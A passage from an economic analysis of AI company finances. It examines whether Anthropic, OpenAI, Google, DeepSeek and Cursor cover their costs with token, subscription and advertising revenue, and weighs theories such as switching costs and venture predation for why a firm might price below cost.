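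Anthropic also reports an adjusted operating margin, which was 15% in the third quarter and 19% in the second. The 11% that Mowshowitz quoted from Bloomberg in October predates the amendment. The adjustment removes the donation charges and $1.1 billion of share-based pay, which turns the $567 million loss into a profit of about $2.5 billion. Removing the donations is fair for judging what inference costs. Removing the share-based pay is more doubtful, since employees would presumably want cash if they didn't get shares. With only the donations removed, the margin is about 8%.

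### The $23.3 billion net loss

Anthropic's net loss for the same quarter was $23.3 billion, far larger than its operating loss. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) attributes the net loss largely to computing costs. Those costs can't account for most of it, because they totaled $9.9 billion and revenue more than covered them.

According to Sacra, $21.9 billion of the loss came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. When Anthropic's shares rise in value, so does the amount it owes the noteholders, and accounting rules require the company to record the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Mowshowitz explains the first half's loss of about $80 billion in the same way. Over the first nine months of the year, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion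 more cash than they used.

The net loss is therefore almost useless as evidence about token prices, because it would have been smaller if investors had valued the company less highly.

### Costs that haven't arrived yet

Anthropic's future computing bill is a better reason for doubt. The company has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30.

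At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would spend about $39 billion a year on computing. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $80 billion by the end of October. If revenue stayed at that rate, computing commitments for the coming year would take up about 87% of it, compared with the 58% that computing took in the third quarter. Anthropic would then have idle chips, and its cost per token would rise, as the arithmetic of batching implies. Prices that comfortably cover costs at this autumn's traffic could be too low to cover them if the machines were half empty.

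Suppliers have taken on some of this risk. Dina reports that Broadcom, a chip designer, has agreed to absorb losses on a $63 billion chip lease if Anthropic defaults. The guarantee presumably gets Anthropic better terms than it could get alone, which makes it a kind of subsidy. But deliveries under the lease start in 2027, so the guarantee doesn't affect 2026 margins.

### OpenAI

OpenAI loses much more money than Anthropic. Its audited accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, for an operating margin of minus 160%. The writer Ed Zitron made the accounts public, and the *Financial Times* verified them, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors.

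Press reports put OpenAI's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at about $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion. OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, while Anthropic spent 85 cents on its own adjusted measure. The two companies may not adjust for the same things, but no plausible difference in method would close the gap.

None of this shows how much OpenAI spends on serving customers. Two margins reported for 2025 give very different estimates. OpenAI's "compute margin", which deducts only the cost of computing for paying users, was about 70%. Its adjusted gross margin, which deducts additional costs, was about 33%. On revenue of $13.07 billion, these margins imply serving costs of about $3.9 billion and $8.8 billion respectively.

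Free users probably account for much of the $4.8 billion difference. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August 2026, and most of them don't pay. The dates may also matter, because OpenAI's costs were changing quickly and the 70% figure is for October 2025, while the 33% figure is for the whole year.

OpenAI's margin is positive on either figure, so its revenue covered the cost of serving its paying customers. If the 33% includes free users, revenue covered the cost of serving them too. But the safety margin is much thinner than Anthropic's, and it depends on one supplier. About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 went to Microsoft, which reportedly charges it less than the market rate. If that share also applies to the $8.8 billion, Microsoft's charges would have to be about 60% higher to eliminate the margin. A discount that deep would be surprising, but the discount in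 the earlier example, with chips at $1 an hour instead of $2, was even deeper.

OpenAI's 33% and Anthropic's 85% are for different years, and the companies have different kinds of customers, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI prices its tokens far more aggressively. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's gross margin was about 12%, well below OpenAI's for that year. Anthropic gets 79% of its revenue from customers who pay by use, mostly businesses, and its revenue rises as they use more tokens, while ChatGPT users who pay nothing or a flat fee can double their use without adding any revenue.

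### One model's profit and loss

A company's yearly accounts mix income from models already on sale with the cost of building the next ones. In their study of GPT-5, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho of the research group Epoch AI tried to separate the two by asking whether one generation of models earned back what OpenAI had spent on it.

They took the months in 2025 when GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model and treated everything the company sold in that time as one bundle, since OpenAI doesn't publish revenue by model. They then subtracted costs in stages:

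1. Revenue minus the cost of running the models left a gross margin of about 30%.
2. Salaries, marketing and other running costs used up more than that margin, so the bundle made an operating loss.
3. The research that had produced GPT-5 came on top of the loss, and OpenAI brought out a successor before GPT-5 could pay for it.

The 30% is based on estimates, because OpenAI hasn't published the costs, but it is close to the 33% adjusted gross margin reported for the whole year. Both figures suggest that OpenAI's revenue from inference in 2025 covered the cost of running its models, but not the combined cost of running and developing them.

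The third step is the hardest to interpret because some of the research that went into GPT-5 also went into its successors, so charging all of it to GPT-5 overstates that model's costs. A company can lose money every year because its models never pay for themselves, or because development costs keep growing from one generation to the next, even though each model eventually pays for itself. OpenAI's 2025 accounts are consistent with either explanation.

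Anthropic's half-year figures are clearer. Its revenue was $16.3 billion, more than the $12.1 billion total of its cost of revenue ($2.4 billion) and research spending (about $9.7 billion, if that is what Kahn's figure covers). Customers therefore paid enough to cover the tokens they used and all of the company's research in those six months, including work on unreleased models.

### Google and the Chinese companies

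Google's accounts don't show whether it loses money on Gemini inference. Its parent company, Alphabet, reports revenue and operating profit for its cloud business as a whole, which rents out computers and sells office software as well as Gemini tokens. Some of that revenue comes from Anthropic, a competitor that has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud. Google Cloud could therefore be profitable even if Google loses money on Gemini. Google also uses Gemini in products like Search, which make their money from advertising. It runs the models on chips it designs itself, so the cost assigned to a Gemini token depends partly on what one part of Google charges another for those chips.

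DeepSeek is a private company and publishes no accounts. Its theoretical cost-profit ratio of 545% equals a gross margin of about 84%. That is nearly the same as Anthropic's margin, but Anthropic's is based on revenue it received. DeepSeek's figure also leaves out the costs of training and staff. Since February 2025 the company has changed its models and both cut and raised its prices, so the ratio is a poor guide to its margin in late 2026.

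Two other Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and have to publish accounts. Their company-wide margins are hard to compare with the price of a token, because Zhipu also installs models on customers' own machines and MiniMax earns much of its revenue from consumer apps.

### The four cost tests, company by company

The table gives the most likely answer to whether each company's revenue covers its costs. Each answer is for all of a company's customers taken together, so a company with a "yes" may still lose heavily on some of them.

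| Does revenue cover… | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (Gemini) | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost? | Almost certainly, even with short-term chips | Probably | Not disclosed | Probably, at list prices |
| Average variable cost? | Yes: gross margin of 85% in early 2026, and 42% in the third quarter after all computing | Probably: 33% or 70% in 2025, depending on what counts | Not disclosed | Probably at list prices; unknown once free use counts |
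| Long-run cost, with the model's training? | Yes, in the first half of 2026 | No for GPT-5, on Epoch AI's estimate | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Full company cost? | Roughly break-even: operating margin of −4% over nine months, slightly positive without the donation charges | No: −160% in 2025, and about −109% (adjusted) in the third quarter of 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

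## Which users pay less than they cost?

Subscribers who run agents up to the limits of their plan almost certainly pay less than it costs to serve them, and so do most people who use ChatGPT for free. Some coding apps have also charged customers less than the apps spent on them, though the companies that made the underlying models probably still earned a profit. The relevant measure for all these groups is average variable cost.

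### Heavy subscribers and the $14,000 figure

In June 2026 SemiAnalysis tested how much use a flat monthly fee could buy. It ran long coding and agent tasks on OpenAI and Anthropic plans until it reached the weekly limits, then valued the use at standard API prices. TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* (2026) reports that the $200 ChatGPT Pro 20x plan allowed up to $14,000 of use and the $200 Claude Max 20x plan roughly $8,000. By July SemiAnalysis put the OpenAI figure at about $12,000, according to the newsletter Fireside Alpha (2026).

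The $14,000 is what a customer would have paid for the tokens through the API, not what OpenAI spends to produce them. TechSpot's article explains this, but its headline doesn't, and Futurism wrote that the plan "costs OpenAI as much as $14,000".

SemiAnalysis also estimated how much of the allowance a subscriber can use before the plan loses money. The break-even point is 5.7% for the OpenAI plan and 10% for the Claude plan. In both cases, the $200 subscription price covers the cost of serving about $800 of use at API prices, so SemiAnalysis seems to have assumed a gross margin of 75% on API sales. Full use of the allowance would then cost OpenAI about $3,500 and Anthropic about $2,000.

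More generally, if $V$ is the API value of the full allowance, $m$ the gross margin on API sales and $P$ the monthly fee, a subscriber who uses a share $u$ of the allowance costs $uV(1-m)$ to serve. The plan breaks even at

$$u^* = \frac{P}{V(1-m)}$$

The table applies this to the June figures. A margin of 33% matches OpenAI's adjusted gross margin for 2025, and 85% matches the Anthropic margin in Palazzolo's headline.

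| Assumed API margin | ChatGPT Pro 20x: cost of full use | Break-even use | Claude Max 20x: cost of full use | Break-even use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | $9,380 | 2.1% | $5,360 | 3.7% |
| 50% | $7,000 | 2.9% | $4,000 | 5.0% |
| 75% | $3,500 | 5.7% | $2,000 | 10.0% |
| 85% | $2,100 | 9.5% | $1,200 | 16.7% |

In every row of the table, the company loses money on a subscriber who uses the whole allowance. $200 would cover the cost of that usage only if OpenAI's API margin were above 98%. The heaviest subscribers therefore do get a subsidy, but the headlines reported the wrong amount.

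The break-even points may be slightly too high. *The Math Behind Your $20 Subscription of LLM models* (beyond10x, 2026) puts the share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft at 20%. That would leave OpenAI $160 of each $200 fee and lower the break-even point from 5.7% to 4.6%.

A company's average API margin may also not apply to agents, because most of the tokens they use are cached input, which may have a different margin. Anthropic cut the price of cached input on its flagship model by 75% in September. If the new price covers the cost, and the older model cost no more to serve than the new one, the margin on those tokens in June was at least 75% and perhaps much higher.

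Another reason API value is a poor stand-in for cost is that it changes whenever the list price does. The price of the 100-step coding session described earlier fell by 61% on Anthropic's flagship between June and November. If SemiAnalysis had run its test on that model with a similar mix of tokens, its $8,000 of use would be worth about $3,100 at November prices. That drop alone would not mean the subscriber had become cheaper to serve.

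Anthropic met its third-quarter shortage by renting more chips, so the rent on those chips is a better estimate of what its heaviest subscribers cost it than API value is. API value would be the right measure if every chip were busy and each subscriber's request displaced one from a customer paying the full API price.

### Averaging over light and heavy subscribers

A plan's flat fees can cover its total cost even if some subscribers cost far more to serve than they pay. Subscribers' use can vary widely because agents can need up to 1,000 times as many tokens as an ordinary prompt, according to TechSpot.

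Suppose that 100 people have the $200 OpenAI plan. Eighty use 2% of the allowance, fifteen use 10% and five use 80%, so average use is 7.1%. The table shows the monthly profit or loss per person.

| API margin | Light user (2%) | Regular user (10%) | Heavy user (80%) | Average of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +$60 | −$500 | −$5,400 | −$297 |
| 75% | +$130 | −$150 | −$2,600 | −$49 |
| 85% | +$158 | −$10 | −$1,480 | +$51 |

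The plan loses money at a 75% margin, and the five heavy users cause most of the losses. If two of them became light users, the plan would make a small profit. The same pattern of use on the Claude plan would leave an average profit of $58, because that plan's allowance is smaller.

The people who buy a $200 plan are probably not a random sample of subscribers, though, since many presumably upgraded because they kept hitting the limits of a cheaper plan. Subscribers to the $20 plans can also use a larger share of their allowance before they cost more than they pay, about 20% on Claude Pro and 11.4% on ChatGPT Plus. The $200 plans break even at half those shares because they give twenty times the allowance for ten times the price.

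Neither company publishes how much of their allowance subscribers use, but Anthropic's prospectus gives a rough indication. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that Claude Enterprise users who don't write code average less than $75 a month. Anthropic's self-service Enterprise plan charges for use at API rates, according to Sacra. At a 75% margin, $75 of use costs about $19 to serve, so Anthropic would roughly break even on a $20 Claude Pro subscriber who used that much. Subscribers on a flat fee have less reason to limit their use than employees whose company pays by the token, but many subscribers must use much less than $75 worth.

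Anthropic's accounts give stronger evidence. Subscriptions brought in 21% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. If the share was similar in the first half, subscriptions brought in about $3.4 billion in those six months. Anthropic's cost of revenue for the same period, including the cost of serving API customers, was $2.4 billion. Subscription fees would have covered that cost even if subscribers had caused all of it. So Claude subscribers as a group almost certainly paid more than they cost to serve, even though some individuals paid far less.

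OpenAI's accounts don't allow the same check. Its compute margin was about 70% in October 2025, and Fortune (2025) cited a report that its margin on paid accounts was better than Anthropic's. But that was before SemiAnalysis measured the 2026 plans, and OpenAI's top plan allows more use for the same fee. If agents now account for a large share of its subscribers' use, its margin is probably lower in 2026 than it was in 2025.

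### Free users

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2, 2026, according to Sacra. In July, SemiAnalysis had estimated the number of free users at 900 million.

Each free user costs OpenAI very little. Using Sacra's figures, beyond10x attributes 34% of OpenAI's projected 2026 inference bill of $14.1 billion to free users. That is about $4.8 billion for 850 million people, or 47 cents a month each. If nine in ten weekly users still pay nothing, there are now about 1.1 billion free users, who would total about $6.1 billion a year at the same cost per person.

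The 34% estimate is uncertain. OpenAI spent $8.4 billion on inference in 2025, and 34% of that is $2.9 billion for free users. But the 70% compute margin implies $3.9 billion for paying users, which leaves $4.5 billion for free users.

OpenAI may also have found a much cheaper way to serve some of its users. Palazzolo's *OpenAI Discovers New Way to Cut Inference Costs in Half* reported that OpenAI's engineers had more than halved the cost of running existing models and had applied the new techniques to visitors without an account. Serving those visitors then took only a few hundred GPUs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users*. At $2 per chip-hour, 500 GPUs cost about $9 million a year, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. But guests get very few of ChatGPT's features, and it is unclear whether the savings would be as large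 for people with accounts.

Advertising now covers part of the cost. OpenAI began showing ads in February (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026). OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that ad revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reported that the rate had reached $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales on November 30. These rates project a short recent period over a full year, so the last one probably overstates what OpenAI will earn in an ordinary month.

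| Advertising income, annual rate | Share of a $4.8 billion cost | Share of a $6.1 billion cost |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (August) | 21% | 16% |
| $2 billion (before the holidays) | 42% | 33% |
| $3 billion (after Cyber Monday) | 63% | 49% |

The true shares are somewhat lower because selling ads costs money and OpenAI has also tested ads in Go, a paid tier. If OpenAI could halve the cost of serving all its free users, ad revenue at the $2 billion rate would cover about two thirds of the reduced cost, even on the higher estimate. Ad revenue could plausibly cover free ChatGPT's computing costs within a year or two, as it does for free web search.

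Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads, so it has no ad revenue to offset the cost of serving free users. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August, but Google hasn't said how much they cost to serve.

### Customers of apps that resell models

Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers use models from several developers, and it has to buy much of the computing it sells. The Information reported that its gross margin was minus 23% in the quarter ending in January 2026 and later turned positive. In that quarter, Cursor spent $123 serving customers for every $100 they paid.

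This doesn't mean that the tokens cost $123 to produce. Suppose that the whole $123 went to a model developer with a 75% margin on its API:

| | Receives | Spends | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | $100 | $123 | −$23 |
| Model developer | $123 | $31 | +$92 |

The customer paid $100 for $123 worth of tokens, which cost only $31 to produce. The two companies together made money on the sale as long as the developer's margin was above 19%, because the customer then paid more than the computing cost. Anthropic's gross margin was only about 12% in early 2025, so the same sale a year earlier might have lost money for the two companies combined.

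Some startups make their gross margins look better by booking part of their inference spending as marketing, and The Information gives Cursor as an example. Suppose $35 of the $123 was spent on people trying the product for free. If Cursor books that $35 as marketing, its cost of revenue falls to $88 and its gross margin rises from minus 23% to plus 12%, but it still loses $23.

This is reasonable for a short free trial, which works like a free sample. It also shows more accurately whether paying customers cover their own costs, provided the company moves only the cost of computing that non-payers used. It is harder to defend for a permanent free tier, where the cost continues for as long as people use the product. If Cursor's minus 23% already left out some spending of this kind, its full inference bill was even larger relative to revenue.

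OpenAI probably doesn't book much of its free users' computing as sales and marketing. Its audited accounts for 2025 show $5.73 billion of sales and marketing, but only $527 million of that went to Microsoft, its main supplier of computing, according to Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Free users cost several times that $527 million, so most of their computing is probably in the $7.5 billion that OpenAI booked as cost of revenue.

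An app can also avoid paying its supplier's margin by using a cheaper model. Cursor built its own model, Composer 2.5, on an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, according to Sacra. Customers may then pay the same price while the app keeps more of it.

### Who pays the difference?

Light subscribers subsidize heavy ones. At Anthropic, subscription fees seem to cover the cost of serving both groups, so API customers don't need to contribute. At OpenAI, whether they do depends on how many subscribers come close to their usage limits. If subscriptions lose money overall, business customers or investors have to cover the loss.

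Advertisers pay for some of the free use of ChatGPT. Whether paying customers or investors cover the rest depends on which costs are counted. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that from August to December 2025 OpenAI took in $6 billion and spent $4 billion on inference for paid and free users. By that estimate, customers paid for the free users' computing, and investors paid for the research and other spending that the remaining revenue did not cover.

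Free users account for only a small part of the losses that investors are covering. If serving them costs $4.8 billion a year, or about $1.2 billion a quarter, dropping them would have cut OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss of $10.9 billion by about a ninth, or less after counting lost advertising revenue. OpenAI expects to need outside money for a long time. It has raised its forecast of how much cash it will burn by $111 billion, according to The Decoder.

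Cursor's investors funded its customers' discount, and may have thought the growth was worth it. The company's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion in November to $2.7 billion a few months later, and SpaceX obtained an option to buy it for $60 billion. Much of the investors' money became revenue for the model developers, so a developer can report a healthy margin while some of its sales depend on other companies' losses. Anthropic gets about a quarter of its revenue from its five largest customers, so it could lose a lot of business if even one of them relied on investors who then stopped funding it.

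Google can fund free use of Gemini with profits from search advertising and its cloud business, so it doesn't need outside investors to do so. Its in-house chips probably lower the cost too. Google can therefore sustain a subsidy more easily than OpenAI can, and outsiders would find it much harder to detect.

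## Why would a company sell below cost?

Subscribers with the heaviest use, most free users of ChatGPT and, for a while, Cursor's customers paid less than they cost to serve. Economists have several models of why a seller would accept such losses. The models make different assumptions, not all of which hold for AI, and their predictions about later prices differ.

### Switching costs

A switching cost is what a customer loses by changing supplier. A business that has built its software around one company's model might have to rewrite instructions, retest results and retrain staff. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) surveys research on these costs and describes how sellers use introductory offers and penetration pricing to compete for customers they will later have power over.

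In the simplest model, two identical sellers compete for one customer over two years. Serving the customer costs $c_1$ in the first year and $c_2$ in the second, and changing supplier costs the customer $s$. Neither seller can make a binding promise about its second-year price. The prices follow from working backwards:

1. In the second year, the rival can't charge less than $c_2$ without losing money. Switching would therefore cost the customer at least $c_2 + s$ in total, and the current supplier can charge just under that and make a profit of $s$.
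2. In the first year, both sellers know that winning the customer will be worth $s$ a year later. Each is willing to lose up to $s$ to win, so competition pushes the price down to $c_1 - s$.

$$p_1 = c_1 - s, \qquad p_2 = c_2 + s$$

Suppose serving a business costs $60,000 a year and switching sellers would cost the business $20,000. Sellers competing for the business would charge it $40,000 in the first year and $80,000 in the second. The total of $120,000 equals the seller's cost for the two years, so the customer ends up no worse off than without switching costs, and the first-year loss isn't predatory. Sellers offer a smaller discount if the customer may not be around later. With a 30% chance that the business won't need the service in the second year, they would take only $14,000 off the first-year price, making it $46,000.

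Falling costs can hide this pattern. If the cost of serving the business drops to $20,000 in the second year, the second-year price is $40,000, the same as in the first. The customer sees a flat price while the seller's margin goes from minus 50% to plus 50%. AI prices haven't risen, but that is weak evidence against penetration pricing unless they have fallen as fast as costs.

Anthropic's gross margin rose from about 12% to 85% in a year. The rise resembles the second year of this model, but lower serving costs and better AI models are a more likely explanation. Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold over the same period, so most of its sales in early 2026 were business it didn't have a year before. Under this model, a seller with so much new business to win should still be keeping prices low.

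The two-year model also exaggerates how much a seller can earn back, because it ends before a rival can respond. In a market that continues, a rival can offer to cover the customer's switching cost in return for their future business. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2006), in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?*, show that when products are identical, the current supplier can then charge up to $(1-\beta)s$ above cost each period, where $\beta$ is the value today of a dollar received next period. If $\beta$ is 0.9, the business with a $20,000 switching cost pays at most $2,000 a year above cost. The discounted total over all future years is $20,000, so the seller can recover the switching cost only once.

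Switching costs can therefore explain only some AI subsidies. At a 75% API margin, a subscriber who uses the whole allowance of the $200 ChatGPT plan costs OpenAI about $3,300 a month more than the fee, or nearly $40,000 a year. OpenAI could recover that only from someone who would lose about as much by leaving, and a programmer can change coding tools for far less. In the earlier example of 100 subscribers, the average loss was $49 a month, or $588 a year, which is a much more plausible sum to earn back. Switching costs might therefore justify a plan that loses a little on its average customer, but the large losses on a few heavy users are more likely a side effect of selling everyone the same plan.

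### Switching costs can also lower prices

On an API, new and old customers usually pay the same list price, so a seller that raises it to profit from existing customers becomes less attractive to new ones. Dubé and colleagues simulated this conflict with two sellers whose products differ and customers who sometimes switch despite the cost. As switching costs increased, average prices first fell and then rose. In one simulation, the switching cost was six times the cost of making the product and customers stayed loyal 77% of the time, yet the average price was lower than with no switching cost.

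Small switching costs can lower prices. They let the current supplier charge a bit more but force its rival to charge a bit less, and these effects roughly cancel out. Both sellers also have an extra reason to cut prices, because a customer won today will probably buy again. This argument depends on sellers looking ahead. When Dubé and colleagues made the sellers in their model ignore the future, switching costs always raised prices. The argument also works best when the sellers are about equally attractive, since otherwise most customers buy from the stronger seller at its higher price.

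*Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* uses households' purchases of refrigerated orange juice and margarine to test whether real switching costs are small enough to lower prices. The estimated costs were 15% to 60% of the purchase price, and simulated prices fell at those levels. The final version, published in 2009, reports reductions of up to 18%.

Frontier models share some of the relevant features of the juice market. They differ from each other, customers buy them repeatedly, and their sellers clearly plan ahead. The effect of switching costs on prices also depends on timing and market structure. Rhodes (2013), in *Re-examining the Effects of Switching Costs*, finds that switching costs are more likely to raise prices in the short run than in the long run. Fabra and Garcia, in *Dynamic Price Competition with Switching Costs*, reach a similar result and conclude that switching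 costs should worry regulators only in concentrated markets. In their model, the dominant firm charges more than its smaller rival and gradually loses market share to it.

### Two-sided platforms

A two-sided platform serves two groups that benefit from each other's presence, such as the users of a search engine and the businesses that advertise on it. The economists Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole, and separately Mark Armstrong, worked out how such a platform should set its prices. In Armstrong's version, the price for a member of side 1 is

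$$p_1 = c_1 - \alpha_2 n_2 + \mu_1$$

where $c_1$ is the cost of serving that member, $\alpha_2$ the benefit that one more member of side 1 brings to each member of side 2, $n_2$ the number of members on side 2, and $\mu_1$ a markup that is larger when side 1 is less sensitive to price. If the benefit to the other side is large enough, the best price can be below cost, or even below zero.

Free ChatGPT has had two sides, users and advertisers, since OpenAI began showing ads. If it has 1.1 billion free users who each cost 47 cents a month to serve, ad revenue of $2 billion to $3 billion a year comes to about 15 to 23 cents per user per month. If that revenue roughly measures the benefit to advertisers, the rule gives a price of 24 to 32 cents a month before any markup. Such a small fee would hardly be worth collecting and would probably drive many people away, so zero is close to the price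 an ordinary advertising business would choose.

*Venture Predation* (Wansley and Weinstein, 2023) points out that a platform serving two groups, such as users and advertisers, is pricing below cost only if the payments from both together fall short of its costs. It gives the example of Google Maps, which is free to the public and makes its money from advertisers. A new platform may also need to lose money for a time, because each side is waiting for the other to join. Google Search was free before it had any advertising revenue, and OpenAI built up its audience for years before it started selling ads.

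An assistant with an app store would be two-sided as well, since more users attract more apps and more apps attract more users. A plain API mostly isn't two-sided, because a developer who buys tokens doesn't benefit when another developer signs up, and nobody pays the seller for access to either of them. The middle term of the rule is then zero, so the price should be cost plus a markup. Marketplaces that connect developers with many companies' models, such as OpenRouter, are an exception.

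The obvious explanation for why Anthropic offers a free version of Claude is that some free users later become paying ones. Advertising can't explain it, because the free version has no ads.

### Buying users, experience and data

A product has a network effect if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Wansley and Weinstein give the example of two kinds of video recorder, Betamax and VHS. Betamax came first and was in some ways better, but the makers of VHS machines flooded the market. Film companies then released more films on VHS, which made VHS machines more attractive, and Betamax died out. In a market like this, a loss on early customers can pay off for decades.

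Language models don't seem to have a strong network effect, since a model's answers don't improve when another person signs up. A popular model does attract more tutorials and add-on software, but trying a second model is much easier than buying a second video recorder.

Low prices could also pay for experience. If selling more this year lowers next year's costs, the true cost of a token is less than the bill for serving it:

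$$\text{effective cost} = c_1 - \lambda q_2$$

Here $q_2$ is next year's sales and $\lambda$ is how much each additional unit sold this year reduces next year's cost per unit (ignoring interest). Suppose a company spends $6 to serve a million tokens and expects to sell 20 trillion tokens next year. If each additional trillion sold this year cuts next year's cost by one cent per million, it saves the company $200,000, or 20 cents per million tokens sold this year. The company could then sell at $5.80 and recover the loss through next year's savings. To justify a price of $4, each additional trillion would have to cut next year's cost by ten cents per million.

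The cost of serving AI models has certainly fallen, but only the reductions that come from a company's own sales can justify selling below cost. Faster chips would have arrived anyway. A company also can't recover the losses it took to gain experience if competitors quickly copy what it learned.

The most common version of this argument is that cheap AI attracts users, whose conversations provide data that makes the next model better. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, agree that private data is valuable, partly because developers are running out of good public text. But they note that developers can substitute computing for data by having models generate training text, practice against themselves or learn in simulated environments. They cite an estimate, made before GPT-5 came out, that about 70% of its training data would be synthetic. For specialized uses, the most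 relevant data often belongs to the customer, who can take it to another supplier.

Competition so far also suggests that usage data has been useful but not decisive. Elon Musk's xAI started in March 2023 with no chatbot users, although it could draw on its ties to the social network X. Korinek and Vipra report that within 17 months it had one of the three best models on a leaderboard based on users' votes. More recently, Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed OpenAI's, even though ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas 2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026, up from three. If usage data gave the leaders a growing advantage, that gap would probably have widened more.

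Records from coding agents are probably more useful for training than ordinary chats, because when an agent writes a program and runs the tests, the seller can tell from the record whether the work succeeded. That could be a reason to tolerate losses on some heavy subscribers, provided the seller's terms let it train on their work. Korinek and Vipra wrote before coding agents became a large business, so their evidence doesn't settle whether coding agents are different.

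### Investors who sell before the profits arrive

The explanations so far assume that the company itself eventually gains from its low prices. Wansley and Weinstein argue that its founders and early investors can profit even if it doesn't. Venture capital funds, which buy shares in young companies, can give a startup enough money to sell below cost and drive out its rivals. The funds and the founders then sell their shares to later investors who expect years of high prices. Those high prices have to seem likely at the time of the sale, but they don't have to come.

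Venture funds are well suited to this strategy because they need a few enormous successes to make up for many failures. At a US Federal Trade Commission workshop, Wansley cited data in which 6% of venture deals produced 60% of the returns (*Competition Snuffed Out*, transcript, 2024).

Wansley and Weinstein's main case is Uber. The company raised about $24 billion from private investors and used it to pay drivers more and charge passengers less. It made operating losses of about $12 billion from 2014 to 2018. By early 2015 it had over 90% of the American ride-hailing market, but Wansley and Weinstein argue it never had a lasting cost advantage. Competitors copied its app, and many drivers and passengers used more than one service.

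Between January 2018 and July 2021, the price of an Uber or Lyft ride rose by 92%. Wansley and Weinstein see this as the end of the subsidy, although the news report they cite for the figure blamed a shortage of drivers. Uber didn't turn a profit until the second quarter of 2023. By then the venture fund Benchmark had long since made a fortune, turning an early investment of $9 million into about $5.8 billion. (Wansley gave $12 million and $6.75 billion at the workshop.)

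One objection is that later investors should see this coming, since many of them lost money on Uber and on the office-rental company WeWork, which also sold below cost. Wansley and Weinstein reply that even a small chance of owning a monopoly can be worth a high price, and that Uber's failure to secure one was partly bad luck. The reply is fair, but it makes the theory less distinctive, because if later investors are paying for a realistic chance of high prices, they are still betting on recoupment.

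Another objection is that startups often lose money for innocent reasons, such as testing a product or attracting the first users to a platform. Wansley and Weinstein agree, but say predatory prices differ in being both targeted and sustained. Uber, for instance, created fake Lyft accounts to find out what Lyft was paying nearby drivers, then outbid it. Wansley and Weinstein concede that other patient investors could fund the same strategy, but think venture funds are much more likely to.

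The AI companies' accounts don't support the popular comparison with Uber very well. Uber sold rides at a loss, whereas Anthropic's customers paid far more than it cost to serve them, and OpenAI's probably paid more too. Most of the two AI companies' other spending went on research, which Uber didn't need to provide rides. Wansley and Weinstein note that a venture-funded company is most vulnerable to a rival with equally rich investors. AI has several such rivals, as well as open-weight models, which stay on the market even if their developer goes bankrupt.

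Cursor in early 2026 is a closer match. Its investors funded its customers' discount, and if SpaceX uses its option to buy the company, early investors could earn large returns even if Cursor never charges monopoly prices. But there is no sign that Cursor aimed its prices at a particular rival, and its margin later turned positive.

Low prices can also hurt a rival by scaring off its investors, which *Predatory Pricing* (Bolton, Brodley and Riordan, 2000) calls financial-market predation. In one of the paper's cases, which Wansley and Weinstein retell, a cable television company in Sacramento cut its prices so sharply that a new competitor's backers stopped funding it. OpenAI could be vulnerable to this strategy because it depends on outside money, and Google is in the best position to try it because of its advertising profits. At the FTC workshop, Stacy Mitchell of the Institute for Local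 Self-Reliance similarly described Amazon as a company that may lose money in one business while collecting high fees in another. Such a company wouldn't have to raise the low prices later to earn back its losses. Google's accounts don't show whether it sells Gemini at a loss, so for now it's only a possibility that Google is doing this.

A subsidy can do harm even if it never leads to a monopoly. Wansley points out that some drivers bought cars because Uber's pay was temporarily high, and that cities may have put off investing in public transport because rides were temporarily cheap. A business that reorganizes its work around a $200 plan takes a similar risk, because the seller can shrink the allowance at any time.

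### Ordinary reasons for a low price

Competition can push prices below full cost even when no company has a plan for the future. The invented company from earlier spends $6 per million tokens on serving, or $13 including training. If a competitor has a nearly identical model and the same costs, each gains by undercutting the other as long as the price is above $6. They could easily end up at $7, with neither recovering what it spent on training. Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to this point in November 2024, when the top-ranked model beat the fourth-ranked one in only about 58% of comparisons.

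That no longer describes the best closed models. According to Nicolas, the average price of a million tokens from closed models on OpenRouter fell 57%, from $1.21 in January 2026 to $0.52 in October. The price of open-weight tokens fell 70%, from $0.28 to $0.084. Closed models therefore went from 4.3 times as expensive as open-weight models to 6.2 times. These averages also depend on which models people used and how much of their input was cached, so they don't measure price cuts alone. But a company trying to buy market share with subsidized prices would normally let its premium shrink.

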